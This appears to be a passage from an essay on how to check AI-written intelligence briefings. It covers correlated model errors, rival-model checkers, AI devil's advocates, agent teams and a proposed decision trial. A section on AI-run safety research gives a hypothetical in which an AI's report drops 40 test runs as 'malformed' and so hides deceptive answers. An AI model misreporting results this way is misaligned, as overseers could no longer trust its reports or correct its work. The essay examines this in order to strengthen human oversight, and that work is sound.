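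Those models are now old, but newer work has found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got the same legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes could not identify which one.

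Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models from different companies checked whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements. The items they got wrong overlapped by only about 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. This overlap is more relevant to a reader of briefings than the 60% and 87% figures, which cover only questions that both models missed, because a checker is useful whenever it gets right what the writer got wrong. But it is the overlap between checkers, and a checker might share more of a writer's errors.

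Buying AI models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave small, freely available models 300 real claims with evidence for each. A larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma both got 124 of the claims wrong, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The larger Qwen model shared only 88 errors with a smaller Qwen model, and the two gave the same wrong verdict on 65 of those. Both larger models were more reluctant than the small one to reach any verdict, which probably explains much of their overlap.

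### Choosing a rival model and what to give it

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had a Claude model write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and plant 150 errors in them. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 64 of the errors. One such review plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85.

The gain may reflect GPT-5.4's skill more than its difference from Claude, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. The study is small, and no raw output survives from the same-model reviews, so the figures are rough. Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors, so a check by two models does not guarantee accuracy.

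The outside reviewers in Song's experiment also raised false alarms. They sometimes flagged a real tool or feature as non-existent, possibly because their training data did not cover it. A rival model with older training data could similarly reject an accurate report about a brigade that Northland formed last month.

A rival model needs the original reports, as Team B did. If it receives only the finished briefing, it can detect a contradiction but not an omission, so it would miss the fact that the intercepts show no orders for extra ammunition. It should also reach its own conclusion before it is given the first model's. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which a model's score moved towards an earlier score it had been shown, even when it was told to ignore that score.

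An agency can measure shared blind spots before it chooses a checker. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, uses a suitable design, in which each model judges wrong answers from every model without knowing which one wrote them. With this design, the agency can see whether a candidate checker accepts the briefing writer's errors more often than other models' errors. It should test with the writer's real errors, since invented ones may be easier to spot.

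Whoever picks the rival model can also repeat Team B's selection problem, because some models are much stricter than others and a strict one will find fault with almost anything. Asking an ally for a second opinion may not help. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, warn that shared suppliers could cause the same failure in several ministries and allied governments. A president who asked London to confirm a report might get the same mistake from the same model.

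### Devil's advocates with no career to lose

In Nemeth's experiments, devil's advocates had little effect, apparently because listeners knew the advocates were playing a part. An AI devil's advocate is also playing a part, but it can reply to every argument, and nobody has to risk a promotion by taking the role.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested this with 350 people in 120 groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a prediction from an AI system that the researchers had deliberately trained on skewed data. In most groups, a second AI system then challenged either that prediction or the majority's view. It raised objections only at the start in some of these groups and argued throughout the discussion in others.

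Only the advocate that kept arguing against the AI prediction produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy, and that gain was small and barely significant. It came mainly from cases resembling the system's training data, not from the unfamiliar cases where the system was least accurate and people most needed help.

People who had argued with this AI devil's advocate made the most accurate decisions of any group but rated their own performance and teamwork the lowest. An agency that asks officials whether they like their AI devil's advocate could therefore remove an effective one.

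Some of the same researchers later got stronger results with a broader kind of help. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member held some private information, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5, which was not given the right answer, followed the discussion and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when people seemed to be agreeing too soon. With this help, 56.5% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of the others.

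The experiment cannot show how much the devil's advocacy contributed, because GPT-5 could use all three methods in the same discussion. When it wrote to the whole group, members also revealed more of their private information about the best candidate. An AI system that asks each analyst of Northland for information the others have not heard might therefore be more useful than one that invents objections.

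The Israeli sergeant known as V had an objection but could not get a senior officer to take it seriously. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied people in a milder version of that position, using 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". When an AI system posted its own counterarguments, the atmosphere became more flexible and people were more satisfied.

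In another version, the junior could also send the system a private message, which the system would reword and post as its own. Juniors participated more in this version, but felt less safe and less satisfied. Relaying a warning through a machine hides who sent it, but also hides the fact that someone with direct knowledge believes it. V's superiors might have dismissed such a warning even more easily.

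In interviews reported in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior participants disagreed about the value of an AI devil's advocate. One felt less alone, saying, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought people should save their energy if the outcome would be the same.

### Structured techniques run by software

An AI system can fill in a matrix for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in seconds and will not skip a row from fatigue. But adding up only the negative ratings discards the same information whether an analyst or an AI supplies them. An analyst who receives a completed matrix may also never think of explanations that it leaves out.

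Pavlíček and colleagues tested a related procedure called a Tribunal, in which models argue over evidence under fixed rules. One model proposes findings about a claim and supports each with a quotation, while another looks for counter-evidence. Ordinary software checks that the quotations exist. A third model judges what each quotation establishes, without seeing which side it is meant to support. The software then works out a verdict or gives none.

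| Method, using the same small model | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One reading | 186 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 |
| Tribunal's verdict where it gave one, otherwise the single reading | 195 |
| Majority of five readings, with the evidence in a different order each time | 196 |

The Tribunal did worse when used alone, mainly because it gave no verdict on 132 claims. It helped a little as a second stage, but asking the model five times helped as much with a similar amount of computing. A larger model might use the procedure better, although one in the same experiment did not.

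One of the 300 claims was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The evidence put the share between 8% and 11%. The models in one version of the Tribunal agreed that this refuted the claim, but a rule meant to prevent unfair comparisons blocked the finding because the claim did not specify a time period, even though the comparison was an obvious one to make.

Another claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The researchers had removed the relevant evidence to test whether the models would decline to answer. Instead, the models quoted an unrelated passage about a prank website called React 365, and the Tribunal marked the claim as refuted. The quotation was genuine, so it passed the software's check. An AI-written briefing could likewise cite a real intelligence report for every sentence and still be wrong.

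A structured matrix allows one check on an AI writer that would not work on a human analyst. An analyst who has read about Northland's field hospital cannot forget it, but an AI system can be run again without that information. Suppose the matrix shows that the system's conclusion depends mainly on a report that no ammunition has been ordered. An inspector can run the system 20 times with that report and 20 times without it, then compare the answers. If they hardly differ, the matrix is an inaccurate account of how the system reaches its conclusion. This test provides much better evidence than the system's own explanation.

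### Scoring an AI forecaster

The Brier score works the same way for an AI system as for a person, and an AI system will readily give a number. For a fair comparison, the system and human forecasters must answer the same questions on the same day, with the same evidence, before anyone knows the outcome. Testing a model on past events is risky because it may have learned the outcomes during training.

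An AI system can also make 200 forecasts about Northland in a morning, but if they all assume that its president wants peace, one wrong assumption could make most of them wrong. Scoring them therefore reveals far less about the system's accuracy than scoring 200 forecasts about unrelated events. A score also applies only to the version of the model that made the forecasts. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, the agency will be using a different version by the time it can score a prediction about next year. It could keep the old version running for comparison, or give each new version the questions that are still open.

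A language model that does well on multiple-choice questions may still write poor briefings. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues), a July 2026 survey of 74 studies, contrasts two tests of language models. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 91%, while human experts averaged 72%. The other test was based on analysts' real work, which involves sorting incoming reports, searching for more and writing up the result. In that test, no model produced acceptable reports on complex attackers. Newer models would probably do better on both tests, but an agency still needs to test a model on the work it plans to give it.

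### Nine agents and nobody in charge of safety

Agencies may soon use teams of AI agents to produce a briefing, with one agent collecting reports, another writing and a third editing. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that having agents criticise one another, a seemingly natural remedy, did not reliably help with a comparable problem.

Researchers compared a single AI agent with a team of nine, one manager and eight programmers, that ran on the same model. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to put first.

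With three of the five models tested, the share of cases caught by the teams' programs was on average 35 to 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agents' programs. The gap was small with the other two. Agents in teams tended to finish their own piece and leave the rest to others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The teams less often tested the whole program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, or tried to fix it when they noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

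The researchers tried review by fellow programmers, by dedicated reviewers and by the manager. None reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. The safety lead alone gave uneven results. The combination also worked best on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, but with one model it only partly closed the gap.

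All the models were Anthropic's, and the standard of good behaviour was a single agent's choice, so the results may not apply everywhere. Still, they suggest that an agency using AI writers might make one agent responsible for ensuring that the briefing as a whole does not mislead the reader, and let that agent reopen any section. Israel's devil's advocates could criticise all assessments but could not change them.

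A safety lead that runs on the same model as the rest of the team can fix neglect, but it is poorly placed to correct a false belief that all nine agents share. The agency still needs a checker with different blind spots to correct such beliefs.

### When the briefing is about AI research

People who direct AI systems in safety research increasingly depend on briefings too. The systems run experiments, analyse the results and write reports, which the overseers read before deciding what to do next. The overseers still make the decisions, but they may rely largely on the AI systems' judgement.

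Suppose an AI reports that a new training method cut deceptive answers from 12% to 2.5%, and lists three options for further work. The overseer rejects the recommended option and picks the second on the list, a test on longer conversations. But the report left out 40 of the 400 final test runs as "malformed", and 30 of those contained deceptive answers. With those runs included, the rate is 39 out of 400, or nearly 10%, so the method barely works. The overseer's choice looks like a human correction, but it only changes the next step and leaves the misleading result unchallenged.

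Four questions help to show whose judgement a correction rests on:

| Question | Mostly the overseer's judgement | Mostly the AI system's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | The overseer wrote down the question, and what would count as failure, before the work began | The overseer picks from the options in the report |
| Who can open the raw data? | A person can read every run, including the excluded ones | People see summaries and selected examples |
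| Who chooses the checker? | The overseer chose it and has tested it on known errors | The system under review chose it or wrote its instructions |
| How many reports can people sample? | Enough to find a realistic rate of error, picked at random | Only those that the system flags |

Access to the data matters most in this example, since anyone who opened the 40 excluded runs would have seen the problem. But access is of little use without time to check the reports. Suppose 2% of a system's reports are seriously misleading. An overseer who checks 30 random reports against the raw data has about a 45% chance of finding at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 150 reports, which at an hour each is nearly four weeks' work for one person. And if all 30 are sound, the true rate of misleading reports could still be almost 10%.

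An overseer with less time could check every report that would change an important decision, plus a random sample of the others. The random sample is needed because the reports influence which decisions seem important. The overseer should draw it personally, just as a tax inspector does not let a company choose which receipts to show.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two leading AI companies gave outsiders some of this access in late 2026. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), comparing the evaluators to examiners who work inside a bank. OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, appears in both.

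| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Limits on publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Independent publication, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Its arrangement with METR looks stronger than OpenAI's on access to the raw data, because an employee can follow an unexpected lead that an agreed scope may rule out. OpenAI's arrangement has more variety, because its four organisations may notice different things. METR works with both companies, so its findings at one are not a fully independent check on its findings at the other.

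The limits on publication are reasonable in principle, since a report could reveal trade secrets or explain how to defeat a safeguard. But outside readers can't judge what a redaction hides, and a delay could keep criticism from them until after the company releases the model. It would help if the evaluators could always publish their overall conclusion on time and say how much text the company removed and whether that changed the meaning.

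Six evaluators can sample only a small part of a large company's research, so they do not replace the overseer's own checks. They could still test those checks, for instance by planting a misleading report and seeing whether anybody notices it.

### A trial that would measure decisions

Most of this research measures whether an AI system's answers are right, but a leader needs to know whether a briefing leads to better decisions. Palmieri and colleagues found that none of the studies in their survey measured this. Fourteen of the studies dealt mainly with collecting open-source intelligence, and only four with supporting decisions. Only one system built for this work had a measured rate of invented facts, which was 4% under favourable conditions that other researchers could not reproduce.

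The evidence gap is at least as wide in foreign policy. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers and found 12 that evaluated AI for foreign-policy work. They relied mainly on titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some, and governments may have run secret tests. But there is little public evidence that AI-written briefings improve decisions.

A useful trial could give about 500 officials evidence-based briefings on invented countries, so that neither the people nor the models would know the answers in advance. The researchers would assign each official at random to one of five groups:

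- a briefing by human analysts;
- an AI-written briefing;
- an AI-written briefing checked by the same model;
- an AI-written briefing checked by a different model with the original evidence;
- an AI-written briefing, plus time to open any three of the original reports.

Each official would handle two cases, one with a sound briefing and one with a serious error, in random order. Some of the errors should be omissions, and the AI-written briefings should contain only errors that AI writers have made in practice. The official would then choose an action, such as warning Northland's neighbour, moving forces or waiting. The researchers would score the choice by how bad its consequences would be, on a scale fixed before the trial.

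If a check reduced bad decisions on the flawed cases from 60% to 40%, a trial with groups of about 100 would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial needs the sound cases just as much, because a check that made officials distrust every briefing would also catch many of the errors in the flawed ones.

Officials in such a trial would soon learn to expect mistakes and would read more carefully than they do at work. A second stage should therefore run for several weeks inside an agency's training programme, with a serious error in only one briefing in 50. By the fortieth sound briefing, some of the officials given access to the original reports will probably have stopped opening them.
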